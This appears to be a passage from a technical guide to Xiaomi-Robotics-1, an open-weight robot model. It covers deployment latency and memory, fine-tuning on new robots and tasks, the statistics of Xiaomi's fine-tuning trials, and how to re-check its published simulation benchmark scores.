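A team can check this by reading the code. The deployment program should start predicting the next chunk before the current one has finished, pass some of the remaining movements to the DiT, and skip the part of the new chunk whose time has passed. A program that only runs the network in the background does just the first of these and could produce jerky movements.

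The checkpoint also has to match, because a DiT trained without prefixes may respond badly to one, however good the deployment code is. Guo and colleagues' recipe for the general post-training stage doesn't mention prefixes, and they introduce the asynchronous recipe only for the four new jobs. A team with the general checkpoint may therefore have to run it synchronously or fine-tune it with prefixes first.

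Xiaomi-Robotics-1 measures arm movements from the gripper's current position, which also complicates reusing the old code. That position has changed by the time the second prediction starts, so the program has to recalculate the remaining movements from the new position before it uses them as a prefix.

None of this has to affect the benchmark scores. A real robot's surroundings keep changing while the network calculates, but a simulator can stop its clock, so a team can re-evaluate a checkpoint in a simulated kitchen with the simple synchronous method.

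### Memory, hardware and response time

The 5B model's weights take up 10.2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The vision-language part accounts for about 8.8 gigabytes and the DiT for about 1.2 gigabytes, with small components and rounding making up the rest. At four bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 20.4 gigabytes.

The computer also needs memory for the cache and intermediate results, and the amount depends on the number of cameras and the image resolution. A graphics card (GPU) with 16 gigabytes is probably enough for the 5B model at two bytes per parameter, and 24 gigabytes leaves ample room. The 10B model would be a tight fit even on a 24-gigabyte card.

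Response time is harder to predict because the only documented figure is for Xiaomi-Robotics-0. Xiaomi measured 80 milliseconds per prediction for that model on an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

| | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (5B) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.7 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Weights at two bytes per parameter | 9.4 GB | 10.2 GB |
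| Layers in the DiT | 16 | 36 |
| DiT runs per chunk | 5 | 5 |
| Documented GPU | RTX 4090 | None |
| Documented time per prediction | 80 ms | None |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is likely to take somewhat longer than the older model's 80 milliseconds on the same card, unless Xiaomi has made the code more efficient. The two models are close in total size, but the newer DiT has more than twice as many layers. These run one after another, five times per chunk, which makes 180 layer calculations instead of 80. The number of camera images would also affect the time.

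Xiaomi's figure covers only the model's calculation, so teams that plan to buy hardware should measure the full delay themselves, from when the cameras take their pictures to when the robot receives the chunk. Sending images over a wireless network to a computer in another room adds further delay, which an asynchronous prefix also has to cover.

### What an inspector can learn from the weights and code

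Together, the weights and code fully specify how the model calculates a movement. Readers can see the size of every layer, check that the DiT cannot access the extra training tokens, and see how the program prepares the camera images. If the code and the paper disagree, the code determines what the robot does.

The model's 5.1 billion parameters have no obvious meaning on their own, so a team can learn more from experiments than from reading them. It can record one scene in front of the sofa, fix the starting noise, and change one input at a time. For example, it might paint the pink pillow out of the image, replace "left" with "right" in the instruction, or cover one of the cameras. If the action chunk hardly changes when the pillow is removed, the model was not using the pillow's position in that scene.

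The same team could repeat the prediction a hundred times with different noise. If the chunks all agree, the model consistently predicts one way of doing the job. If a few would send the gripper into the armrest, the team has found a risk that a single successful trial would have missed. Anyone with the checkpoint and the recorded images can repeat this test exactly without a robot, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers.

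Alibaba's original Qwen3-VL weights are also public, so an inspector can subtract them from the vision-language part of Xiaomi's checkpoint to see which layers Xiaomi's training changed most. The differences don't show what the model learned in those layers. Many commercial models can't be compared this way.

The weights can't be used to trace a behavior back to the training data that caused it. Each training step slightly changes a great many parameters, and later steps change the same ones again, so the final values are sums of contributions that nobody can separate. Suppose the robot always picks up pillows by one corner. The habit may come from the people who used handheld grippers, from Xiaomi's robot operators, or from the way the two kinds of data combined. Inspecting the final weights can show that the preference exists and which parts of the image trigger it, but not which recordings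 caused it.

If Xiaomi published both the pre-trained and post-trained versions of the same model, a team could at least narrow down where the preference comes from. It could give both versions the same picture with a suitable text and check whether the preference was already there before the model learned from robot data.

Researchers can estimate how much a particular training example affected a particular output. Their methods generally compare how training on each would change the weights, so they require the example itself. An outside team could try this on Xiaomi-Robotics-1 with the three public robot datasets, but not with Xiaomi's own robot recordings or the handheld recordings from pre-training.

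The weights don't show how much data Xiaomi used either. Each parameter takes up two bytes whether the model was trained on a thousand hours of data or a hundred thousand, and the file contains no count of the recordings. An inspector can measure how well the model performs and may find the result consistent with a very large and varied collection, but the figure of 100,000 hours is Xiaomi's claim and can't be confirmed from the weights.

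## Adapting the model to a new task or robot

A team whose task isn't covered by Xiaomi's data, or whose robot differs from Xiaomi's, has to record its own demonstrations and fine-tune a released checkpoint on them. The August release includes training code that Xiaomi calls "real-robot post-training". The team needs to know whether this code suits its purpose, how to convert its recordings, and how much improvement to expect.

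### What the released training code does

In practice, outside teams can use the code only for fine-tuning, whichever meaning of "post-training" Xiaomi intended. Xiaomi's general stage used more than 7,200 hours of recordings from its own robots. The announced release doesn't include those recordings, so even a team with the exact program Xiaomi used would have to supply its own data.

According to a reposted notice from Xiaomi, the code for fine-tuning its earlier model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, for a specific task covered data processing, training and inference. Judging from that release, the August code probably has the same three parts.

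The configuration files in the repository should show whether a training recipe is for the general stage or for fine-tuning. If a file mixes image-and-text data, public robot data, labelled handheld recordings and Xiaomi's robot data in the ratio 0.5 : 0.5 : 0.5 : 8.5, it belongs to the general stage. If it instead loads a finished checkpoint and a single folder of demonstrations, it is for fine-tuning.

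The announcement, as 凤凰网科技 and TechNode report it, does not specify a starting checkpoint, data format or hardware requirements. The paper describes how Xiaomi fine-tuned the model but leaves out some details.

| Part of the pipeline | Xiaomi's own fine-tuning | What to look for in the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | The post-trained model | Whether Xiaomi published this checkpoint |
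| Data | 36 or 144 hours of demonstrations of four tasks | File format and required camera views |
| Configuration | Asynchronous training recipe | Learning rate, batch size and number of steps, which the paper omits |
| Hardware | Not reported | Number of GPUs and memory per GPU |
| Output | Apparently one model for all four tasks | Whether the program saves all the weights or a small add-on |

### The steps of a typical fine-tuning run

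Open-source robot models have fairly similar training pipelines, so other projects give a good idea of the work involved. StarVLA's *Use Your Own LeRobot Dataset*, a guide to a different open-source VLA framework, has five steps:

1. Convert the recordings to LeRobot, a common file format for robot data.
2. Describe the robot, so that the program can tell which recorded numbers belong to which part of it.
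3. Add the dataset to the list of data to train on.
4. Choose the training settings.
5. Start the training.

In *χ₀*, Yu, Sima, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0.5 to flatten, fold and hang clothes. Their instructions add an easily overlooked step, calculating the normalisation statistics that the program uses to rescale movements before training.

One common method subtracts the average and divides by the spread. If the forward movements in a dataset average 2 cm with a spread of 4 cm, a movement of 6 cm becomes (6 − 2) / 4 = 1. When the trained model outputs 1, the robot's program reverses the calculation and moves the gripper 6 cm. With statistics from another dataset, say an average of 2 cm and a spread of 8 cm, the same output would move it 10 cm, so the checkpoint has to be kept with the statistics used to train it.

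Fine-tuning takes much more memory than running the model. For π0.5, Yu and colleagues list more than 8 gigabytes of GPU memory for running the model and more than 70 for fine-tuning all its weights. They used eight A100 data-centre GPUs. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, takes more than 22.5 gigabytes.

Xiaomi's 5B model is larger than π0.5 and will probably need more memory to fine-tune. A standard training set-up keeps about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for running averages. For 5.1 billion parameters, this is about 82 gigabytes, before counting intermediate results. Full fine-tuning would therefore require several large GPUs or a memory-saving technique. Small laboratories may be unable to adapt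 the model unless Xiaomi's code supports LoRA.

### How the model represents an arm movement

The next job is to convert the recorded movements into the numbers the model uses. Guo and colleagues define each arm movement as

a(t+i) = T(t)⁻¹ · T̂(t+i)

T(t) is the gripper's current pose, or its position and orientation measured from the robot's base. T̂(t+i) is the target pose *i* steps later. Multiplying by the inverse of the current pose gives the target pose relative to the gripper.

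The formula amounts to two smaller calculations. If *p* is the gripper's position and *R* the rotation matrix for its orientation, then

change in position = Rᵀ(p̂ − p)

change in orientation = RᵀR̂

Suppose a single-arm robot moves its gripper only across a tabletop. Positions are in centimetres, measured forward from the base and then to the left. The gripper starts at (40, 10), pointing left at 90°, and has to reach (40, 15) and turn to 100°. The target position is 5 cm to the left relative to the base, but 5 cm forward relative to the gripper, because the gripper already points left.

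| | Single-arm robot | Handheld gripper in a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Current position | (40, 10) | (120, 60) |
| Current direction | 90° | 0° |
| Target position | (40, 15) | (125, 60) |
| Target direction | 100° | 10° |
| Change seen from the base or room | (0, 5) | (5, 0) |
| Action seen from the gripper | 5 cm forward, 10° turn | 5 cm forward, 10° turn |

The handheld gripper is in a different place and points in a different direction, but the action is the same, so the team doesn't have to put its robot's base in the same position as Xiaomi's.

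Every movement in a chunk is measured from the robot's pose at the start of the chunk. If the gripper advances 2 cm at each of three steps, the actions are 2, 4 and 6 cm, not 2, 2 and 2. A dataset that stores the change from one step to the next needs converting first. To carry out the chunk, the robot's program multiplies the starting pose by each action to get the target poses, then calculates the joint angles that reach them.

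The result also depends on which way the gripper's axes point. Arm manufacturers use different conventions, so "forward" may be the first axis on one robot and the third on another. Guo and colleagues don't state the convention they used to align the axes, so an outside team has to find it in the code and rotate its own data to match. A simple test is to drive the gripper straight ahead, convert the recording, and check that only the entry for forward movement changes.

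The team should also find out which point on the gripper Xiaomi uses to measure position, because the paper covers only the orientation of the axes. If a robot's wrist is 15 cm behind its fingertips, turning the gripper 10° around the fingertips moves the wrist about 2.6 cm. A model trained on fingertip positions but given wrist positions, or the reverse, will therefore make small errors whenever the gripper turns.

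### Fitting a single-arm robot into the shared action vector

Xiaomi uses the same list of numbers, called the action vector, for all its robots. The entries for the base hold a speed, and those for the waist hold a change in position.

The paper doesn't give the number or order of entries, so this layout is only an illustration. Suppose each arm has three entries for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper's opening. Two arms then take up 14 entries. If the base has three more and the waist has one, the total is 18. A robot with one arm and no wheels would have data for seven of them.

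The training program gives each of those seven entries a mask value *m* of 1 and the other eleven a value of 0. If *e* is the error in an entry, the masked loss is

L = Σ m · e²

If each of the seven real entries has an error of 0.1, the loss is 7 × 0.01 = 0.07. The network's outputs for the other eleven entries might each be off by 2. Without the mask, these would add 11 × 4 = 44 to the loss, and training would almost entirely correct outputs for parts the robot doesn't have.

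Filling the gaps with zeros but leaving out the mask would train the model not to move a second arm, and it might still behave that way if the team later bought one.

A team with a single-arm robot also has to decide whether to treat its arm as the left or the right. The three public datasets in Xiaomi's post-training come from single-arm robots, so the safest choice is the side Xiaomi's code uses for those datasets. The datasets made up only a small share of the samples, so a single-arm robot may need more fine-tuning data than Xiaomi's robots did. The format can handle one arm, since Xiaomi has adapted the model to a simulated single-arm robot on the RoboCasa benchmark.

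### Different cameras or a different hand

Moving a camera changes the images but not the action values, since Xiaomi measures those from the gripper. If a team lowers the head camera by 20 cm, the pillow appears in another part of the image while the correct movement stays the same, so the model has to learn the new relation between the two. 三北 (2026) makes the broader point in *小米扔深水炸弹* that a different arm or camera position changes the data for the same task, which makes old recordings hard to reuse.

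A team should therefore mount its cameras in their final positions before it records anything. It also has to find out how many images Xiaomi's program expects and in what order, because swapping the left and right wrist cameras would match each arm with the other arm's images.

Image-editing models may reduce how much a team needs to record. In December 2026 Xiaomi released Xiaomi-Robotics-U1, an open-source model that generates and edits scenes from the viewpoints of a robot's head and wrist cameras, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi opens robotics model that edits training scenes across multiple cameras* (2026). A team could use such a model to change the colour of the sofa or the clutter behind it while keeping the recorded movements. This would add variety to the images but wouldn't supply movements for a new arm or hand.

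A new hand takes more work the less it resembles a two-finger gripper. For a wider gripper, the team mainly has to rescale the action vector's entry for the gripper opening. A suction cup can use the same entry as an on-off switch. A five-finger hand is much harder, because the paper describes no entries for individual fingers. The team could use one number to close all the fingers together, which keeps the model's existing format but gives up most of what the hand can do. Or it could add entries for the finger joints and enlarge the layers that read and write the action vector. The new parts of those layers would be untrained, so the team would need many more demonstrations.

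Changing the robot may be easier than changing the model. Yu and colleagues publish their camera positions and 3D-printing files for their grippers and mounts so that other teams can copy the hardware. Similar plans for Xiaomi's robots would help outside teams considerably.

### Xiaomi's experiment with four new tasks

Guo and colleagues tested fine-tuning on four tasks that they had kept out of Xiaomi's own robot data:

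- Phone packing: put a phone and its manual in a box and close the lid, which takes two coordinated arms.
- Printer refilling: pass a stack of paper from one hand to the other and slide it into the tray without bending it.
- Laundry loading: open a washing machine, bring the basket, load the clothes, move the basket away and close the door.
- Box packing: find five objects named in the instruction and put them in a box.

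The full dataset has 144 hours of demonstrations. A smaller 36-hour set contains a quarter of the data for each task, an average of nine hours per task. If a demonstration lasts two minutes, nine hours is 270 demonstrations, which a small team could record in a week or two.

They fine-tuned three models on each set. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 started from its post-trained checkpoint, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 from its pre-trained checkpoint and π0.5 from its base checkpoint. They then gave each model 10 trials per task.

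Xiaomi lists these success rates on its project page:

| Task | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 36 hours | π0.5, 36 hours | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 144 hours | π0.5, 144 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Printer refilling | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Laundry loading | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Box packing | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

Xiaomi's model performed better overall with a quarter of the training data than π0.5 did with all of it. The gap was widest in printer refilling and very small in box packing.

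Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had a lower average than its successor with both amounts of data. With 36 hours of data, it never completed the laundry task and succeeded in at most 20% of the printer trials. With 144 hours, it reached 100% in box packing, as the other two did.

Guo and colleagues also scored partial progress. In laundry loading, each of the five steps is worth 20 points out of 100. Xiaomi's model averaged 96 points with the smaller dataset, although two of its 10 trials failed. It lost 40 points in total, equal to two steps, so it missed only one step in each failed trial.

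Across all four tasks, Xiaomi's model averaged 90 points with 36 hours of data and π0.5 averaged 66. The same calculation gives averages of about 60 points for Xiaomi's model and 43 for π0.5 in their failed trials alone. A team with a person nearby to help the robot through a difficult step could therefore get more use out of either model than the success rates suggest.

### What 10 trials per task can settle

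With 36 hours of data, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 30 of 40 trials and π0.5 in 16 of 40. The 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of underlying success rates that fit these results reasonably well, are roughly 60–86% for Xiaomi's model and 26–55% for π0.5. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in a thousand. The 95% interval for the gap is about 13 to 52 percentage points, so Xiaomi's lead could be modest or very large.

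With 144 hours, the score was 34 to 21 (intervals of roughly 71–93% and 37–67%). The gap is again too large to be explained by chance in the trials.

The results for single tasks are much weaker evidence. In phone packing, there were 7 successes against 3, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. The intervals, roughly 40–89% and 11–60%, overlap. Of the eight comparisons in the table, only laundry loading with the larger dataset passes the usual 5% threshold, and one such result in eight isn't strong evidence by itself.

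In printer refilling, the success rate of Xiaomi's model fell from 70% to 60% when it had four times as much data. The drop is one trial out of 10, which could be chance, so it doesn't show that the extra demonstrations did harm.

A team would need roughly 25 trials of each model to have a good chance of confirming a real difference between success rates of 70% and 30% on a single task. Smaller differences take many more trials; reliably telling 70% from 50% takes about 90 of each model.

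These calculations also assume that the trials were independent and that only the model differed between them. Guo and colleagues don't report whether they alternated the models, or whether the person judging success knew which one was running. They also don't report repeating the fine-tuning, so the intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

### Whether Xiaomi's own robots gave its model an advantage

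Xiaomi's model had already trained on more than 7,200 hours of recordings from the company's mobile and two-armed robots. If the experiment used the same kinds of robot, which seems likely, the model had learned how they move and what their cameras see before fine-tuning began. π0.5 had to learn both the robot and the task from the same few hours of data. This difference probably favoured Xiaomi's model, but that is an inference, because the paper doesn't compare the test robots with those in the post-training data.

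Guo and colleagues hold nearly the same view, attributing the result partly to large-scale pre-training and partly to the post-training that fits the model to robot bodies. They don't discuss how much of the benefit from post-training would remain on another company's robot.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity with Xiaomi's hardware isn't enough. Xiaomi had trained Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on 338 hours of taking apart Lego models and 400 hours of folding towels, which it collected by teleoperation. The model still failed the laundry task with 36 hours of data, while π0.5 succeeded in 40% of its trials. But folding towels doesn't require a robot to drive around, so those hours may not have helped much with a washing machine.

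Xiaomi-Robotics-1's lead over π0.5 is useful to a team that owns one of Xiaomi's robots, whatever its cause. Most teams have other robots and can expect a smaller lead. They can measure it by fine-tuning both models on the same recordings from a robot that neither company used in training.

Xiaomi could run a more precise test by fine-tuning its pre-trained checkpoint, which was trained only on data from handheld grippers, on the same 36 hours of data. If that version also clearly beat π0.5, prior training on the robots would explain little of the result.

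### The earbud example and work by outside teams

Xiaomi demonstrated its earlier pipeline on the earbud task, for which it had 20 hours of data. The robot has to place small earbuds precisely, and each fits only one of the two slots, left or right. Xiaomi reports that the robot packed three sets in a row without a failure.

The example shows that about 20 hours can be enough for a delicate task. It is weak evidence of reliability, because three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%, and a company naturally picks a good run for a demonstration. The earbud code would still be a useful template for the new model if the team replaced the training recipe and the action format.

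One outside company offers Xiaomi-Robotics-0 as an online service, and its announcement doesn't mention fine-tuning the model. In that announcement, a post on the Open Robotics forum titled *NWO Robotics API*, the company advertises response times under 50 milliseconds anywhere in the world. Xiaomi measured 80 milliseconds for a single prediction, so the advertised figure may cover only the network connection.

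The clothes-folding project based on π0.5 is a better example of what outsiders can do with open weights. Yu and colleagues report a success rate about 3.5 times that of their π0.5 baseline, using 20 hours of data. They combined checkpoints trained on different parts of the data, gave more weight to movements that advanced the task, and had operators take over when the robot made a mistake. They then trained on the corrections. These methods don't need Physical Intelligence's private data, and a team could also try them on Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

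Fine-tuned versions of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 published on Hugging Face should be fairly easy to find, because the site links them to the original model when the uploader names it. Companies can keep their versions private, so the public list will undercount the teams using the model.

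## Checking the published benchmark scores

Xiaomi reports record results for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on four benchmarks in which a simulated robot does household or tabletop tasks. Outsiders can check these scores without a physical robot because the benchmarks' creators publish the simulators, tasks and demonstrations.

The project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* compares each success rate with the second-best published result.

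| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Training data | Episodes | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 24 kitchen tasks, one arm | 300 synthetic demonstrations, apparently per task | 2,400 | 74.5% | World2Act, 72.6% |
| RoboCasa365 | 50 kitchen tasks, some with a moving base | 100 demonstrations per training task | Not given | 57.4% | ABot-M0.6, 46.6% |
| VLABench | 10 tasks, each under five conditions | 500 demonstrations per task | 2,500 | 59.1% | ERVLA, 53.2% |
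| RoboDojo | 42 two-armed tasks | 3,500 demonstrations | 2,100 per run | 13.93% | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, 8.80% |

An episode is one attempt at one task. Xiaomi fine-tuned the model on each benchmark's demonstrations before testing it, as developers normally do. The general post-trained checkpoint wasn't trained on these simulated robots and would probably do badly, so a team that ran it on RoboCasa and got 5% wouldn't have refuted the published 74.5%.

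### What an evaluation pipeline contains

*XPolicyLab* (2026), a paper on shared software for testing robot models, describes an arrangement with two programs. A model server loads the checkpoint and computes movements, and a client runs the simulator. Keeping them apart helps because the model and the simulator often need incompatible software. An episode goes like this:

1. The client sets up the scene, and the server clears anything left over from the previous episode.
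2. The client sends the camera images, the robot's posture and the instruction.
3. The server returns an action chunk.
4. The client carries out some of the movements and sends new images.
5. When the robot finishes or runs out of time, a scoring script decides whether it succeeded.

The evaluation settings can matter as much as the code. StarVLA's *RoboCasa Evaluation*, a guide to testing models on a tabletop version of RoboCasa, limits each episode to 720 simulation steps and uses 12 movements from each predicted chunk, so the model makes at most 60 predictions per episode. If the client used 24 instead, the model would get new images half as often, and the same weights might score differently.

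Some mistakes produce a low score but no error message. *XPolicyLab* gives camera names, colour order and gripper scaling as examples. If the server expects red, green and blue but receives them reversed, a red mug appears blue in the model's input. The simulation still runs normally, so the team may blame the weights for the low score.

Scores also depend on the scoring rules. GINIGEN-AI's *RoboCasa Kitchen Leaderboard* lists NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 at 24.2% on the same tabletop version of RoboCasa, with a "no-collision" figure of 7.0%, which is apparently the success rate when a collision counts as a failure.

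The team also needs the episode seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in each scene. In RoboDojo, a seed controls the objects, their positions, the clutter, the lighting and the background, so two teams with the same seed and simulator version can test the same scenes. The team needs a separate seed for the model's starting noise.

TechNode's account of the August announcement doesn't list the benchmarks that Xiaomi's evaluation code covers, so it is partly unclear what the release includes for each benchmark.

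| Part | RoboCasa, RoboCasa365 and VLABench | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, tasks and scoring script | From the benchmark's creators; Xiaomi's code should specify the version | From the benchmark's creators |
| Tuned checkpoint | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Model server and settings | Probably in Xiaomi's evaluation code | Probably in Xiaomi's code; XPolicyLab provides the connection to the simulator |
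| Episode seeds | Look in Xiaomi's settings | Public layouts from the benchmark's creators |
| Demonstrations for retraining | From the benchmark's creators; VLABench also needs extra labels | From the benchmark's creators |

An outside team needs Xiaomi's tuned checkpoint to re-evaluate the model behind the published scores, and can't get it elsewhere. Without it, the team can only retrain the model. Xiaomi published tuned checkpoints for its earlier model, so it may well have done the same for Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

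### The narrow lead on RoboCasa

RoboCasa's tasks include picking up objects, opening drawers and turning on taps. Xiaomi ran 100 episodes of each task across five kitchens, two of them in styles that don't appear in the training data. The objects were also new to the model.

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 leads World2Act by 1.9 percentage points on this benchmark, but its first place is uncertain. If World2Act's score also comes from 2,400 episodes, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly −0.6 to 4.4 points, and two equally good models would differ by at least 1.9 points about 14% of the time.

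The choice of checkpoint could also account for part of the lead. Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints during fine-tuning, all with a true success rate of 74.5%, tests each on 2,400 episodes and publishes the best result. By chance, that result will be about 1.4 points too high on average. Developers can avoid this by using separate episodes to choose the checkpoint and to measure the published score.

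The rivals' scores also come from different sources. According to GINIGEN-AI, RoboCasa has no official leaderboard, and published results use different protocols. The team behind RLDX-1, another robot model, measured it at 70.6% and reran several others, including π0.5 (62.1%) and GR00T N1.6 (66.2%). Xiaomi's comparison has the same figures. It also includes NVIDIA's Cosmos Policy at 67.1%, which GINIGEN-AI lists separately because NVIDIA used 50 demonstrations and its own protocol.

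Cosmos Policy might do better with 300 demonstrations, so its rank below Xiaomi's model says little about which is the better starting point.

### Recomputing the RoboCasa365 average

RoboCasa365 is a larger version of RoboCasa with 365 tasks and over 2,500 kitchens. Xiaomi tested the model on 50 tasks in three groups. The first group contains "atomic" tasks, which require one skill, such as closing a fridge. The other two contain "composite" tasks, which combine several skills. The model had training demonstrations for the atomic tasks and for one of the two composite groups, which are equal in size.

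| Group | Tasks | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | ABot-M0.6 | Contribution to Xiaomi's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, seen in training | 18 | 80.2% | 79.4% | 0.3 points |
| Composite, seen in training | 16 | 57.1% | 48.3% | 2.8 points |
| Composite, not seen in training | 16 | 32.1% | 7.9% | 7.7 points |
| All | 50 | 57.4% | 46.6% | 10.8 points |

The overall score gives every task equal weight:

(18 × 80.2 + 16 × 57.1 + 16 × 32.1) / 50 = 2,870.8 / 50 = 57.4

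Hugging Face's page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* has 57.6% in the abstract and 57.4% in the team's post below it. Xiaomi later corrected the abstract, but the paper's introduction still has 57.6%.

Rounding can't explain the difference between 57.4% and 57.6%, because it could change the average by at most 0.05 points. For the average to reach 57.6%, one group's result would have to be about half a point higher. The 57.6% may come from an earlier test or be a typo. The leaderboard image that The Decoder reproduces also shows 57.4%, so that is the better figure for a team to check its own result against. The extra 0.2 points would not change the ranking.

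Most of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's lead over Qwen-RobotManip comes from the unseen composite tasks. The two models are almost level on atomic tasks, but on unseen composites Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scores 32.1%, more than twice the next-best result, Qwen-RobotManip's 14.9%. This is the most impressive simulation result and the one most worth checking.

An outside team retraining a model for this test could use the wrong data. Paper Notes' *RoboCasa365*, a summary of the benchmark's original paper, describes a separate experiment in which the creators fine-tuned models on demonstrations from all three groups. A team that did the same would no longer be testing unseen tasks.

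Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* lists shortcuts, such as "composite_unseen", that select the right tasks and data split for a test. An outside team still has to check which tasks its training program loads.

Xiaomi seems to have copied some of the rivals' results here too, because its figures for π0.5, including an average of 16.9%, match those Paper Notes attributes to the benchmark's creators. This is normal practice, but the 40-point gap may partly reflect differences in training. A fairer comparison would fine-tune both models on the same demonstrations, with similar computing time and similar effort spent tuning their settings.

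### Reasoning labels in VLABench

VLABench tests whether a robot can cope with indirect instructions and unfamiliar objects. A person might say "I'm thirsty" instead of asking for a drink. The full benchmark has 100 kinds of task. Xiaomi's test used ten, with 50 episodes per task under each of five conditions:

| Condition | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | ERVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting | 75.6% | 69.7% |
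| New object categories | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| Common sense required | 48.4% | 44.0% |
| Indirect instructions | 55.8% | 58.0% |
| New textures | 62.6% | 47.4% |
| Average | 59.1% | 53.2% |

With 2,500 episodes for each model, the overall gap of 5.9 points is too large to be explained by chance variation between episodes. More than half of the gap comes from new textures. ERVLA does slightly better with indirect instructions. It also has a higher average "intention score", which measures whether the robot understood what the person wanted (70.4 against 69.9). Both differences are small enough to be chance.

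Xiaomi used only the official demonstrations but added labels that state the reasoning behind a movement. For "I'm thirsty", such a label might read, "The person wants something to drink. The bottle contains water, so pick up the bottle." For each training example, there was a 50% chance that the model also had to predict this text.

The nearest rival, ERVLA, uses the same labelling method, so the comparison with it is reasonably fair. ERVLA and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 list six of the same names, which suggests that the two teams overlap. Other rivals, such as π0.5, may not have had such labels, which could explain part of Xiaomi's 11-point lead over π0.5.

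A team that wants to repeat the training needs the labels or the program that generated them, and the announcements of the August release mention neither. With either, the team could fine-tune one copy of the model with the labels and one without, then compare the scores to see how much the labels help. It should also check Xiaomi's code to see whether the model writes out its reasoning during the test or only during training.

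### Score and success rate in RoboDojo

RoboDojo (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest of the four benchmarks, and its results are the easiest to misread because it uses two measures. The success rate counts only completed tasks, while the score also gives credit for partial progress.

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scored 20.07 with a success rate of 13.93%, and Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 13.07 with a success rate of 8.80%. The paper's abstract gives the scores, while the project page gives the success rates. Someone who takes one figure from each could compare Xiaomi-Robotics-1's success rate of 13.93% with Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's score of 13.07 and conclude that the models are nearly equal.

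The benchmark has five groups of tasks, and the overall result is the average of the five groups.

| Group | Tasks | Xiaomi's score | Xiaomi's success rate | Best rival's success rate in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization: new objects, clutter and lighting | 12 | 23.55 | 17.00% | 9.33% |
| Precision: such as putting tubes into narrow holes | 8 | 26.69 | 18.83% | 12.00% |
| Long-horizon: many steps in sequence | 8 | 38.39 | 23.67% | 14.92% |
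| Memory: acting on something no longer in view | 6 | 7.81 | 6.56% | 12.11% |
| Open: new goals with no demonstrations | 8 | 3.94 | 3.58% | 1.67% |

If a successful episode earns 100 points, Xiaomi's failed long-horizon episodes averaged about 19. In the Open group, failed episodes earned almost nothing, so the robot rarely got even partway through a task. Xiaomi's model leads that group too, but it fails more than 96% of the time, so its 32.1% on RoboCasa365's unseen tasks doesn't mean it can handle new tasks in general.

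Averaging with equal weight for each task would raise Xiaomi's success rate to 14.6%, because the memory group has only six tasks. A team that writes its own scoring script could easily average the scores the wrong way.

Xiaomi's percentages probably come from three runs of the benchmark. One run of eight tasks with 50 episodes each makes 400 episodes, and no whole number of successes out of 400 gives 18.83%. But 226 successes out of 1,200 episodes, the total for three runs, does. The other groups' scores also fit three runs, and the leaderboard requires verified results to cover three random seeds. A full re-evaluation would therefore take 6,300 episodes.

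### Memory tasks without earlier images

Memory is the only task group in which Xiaomi's model didn't come first. In one task, an object passes on a conveyor belt and disappears, and the robot must later pick a matching one. In another, a second robot arm puts objects into a basket, and the robot must then do the same in the same order.

Xiaomi gave the model only current images in its tests, so the model can succeed at tasks that require memory only by guessing or from a clue in the current scene. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which has a memory, succeeded at these tasks almost twice as often.

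Xiaomi says its model did much better on these tasks than all the others, but the evidence is weak. Its model succeeded in 6.56% of episodes, and the next-best model, X-WAM, succeeded in 4.67%. Even with 900 episodes each, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time.

The missing history lowers the overall result a little. With Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's memory success rate, Xiaomi's average would be about 15.0% instead of 13.93%.

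An outside team could try to improve the model by fine-tuning it to take a few earlier images as input, since Qwen3-VL can accept several at once. Testing the result wouldn't check the published score, because it would be a new model.

### The leaderboards after July

Xiaomi's project page has images of the RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo leaderboards from 15 July, the day before the announcement. By 4 August, the day after Xiaomi released the weights, its model had fallen from first to second on RoboDojo, with the same figures as in July. *XPolicyLab* reports that G0.5 led on that date with a score of 20.23 and a success rate of 14.88%, and that Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA was third.

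G0.5, from the Chinese robotics company Galaxea, leads by 0.95 points, a gap small enough that chance could explain it. If both models ran three seeds, the margin of error for the difference in success rates is about 1.2 points either way. Both models are well ahead of the third. The order may have changed again since August.

The leaderboard gives Xiaomi's result some outside support because the benchmark's operators run the simulator and the scoring for official results, although the developer can keep the model on its own server. The operators also test each model on hidden layouts, which makes it harder to tune a model to the public ones. Chen and colleagues say a non-profit foundation maintains the leaderboard without commercial funding.

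A verified entry must also come with the checkpoint, the code for training and running it, the settings, and instructions for repeating the test. Xiaomi's entry on 15 July almost certainly didn't meet this rule, because the weights weren't public until 3 August. A team should check whether the entry is now verified and, if so, use its files.

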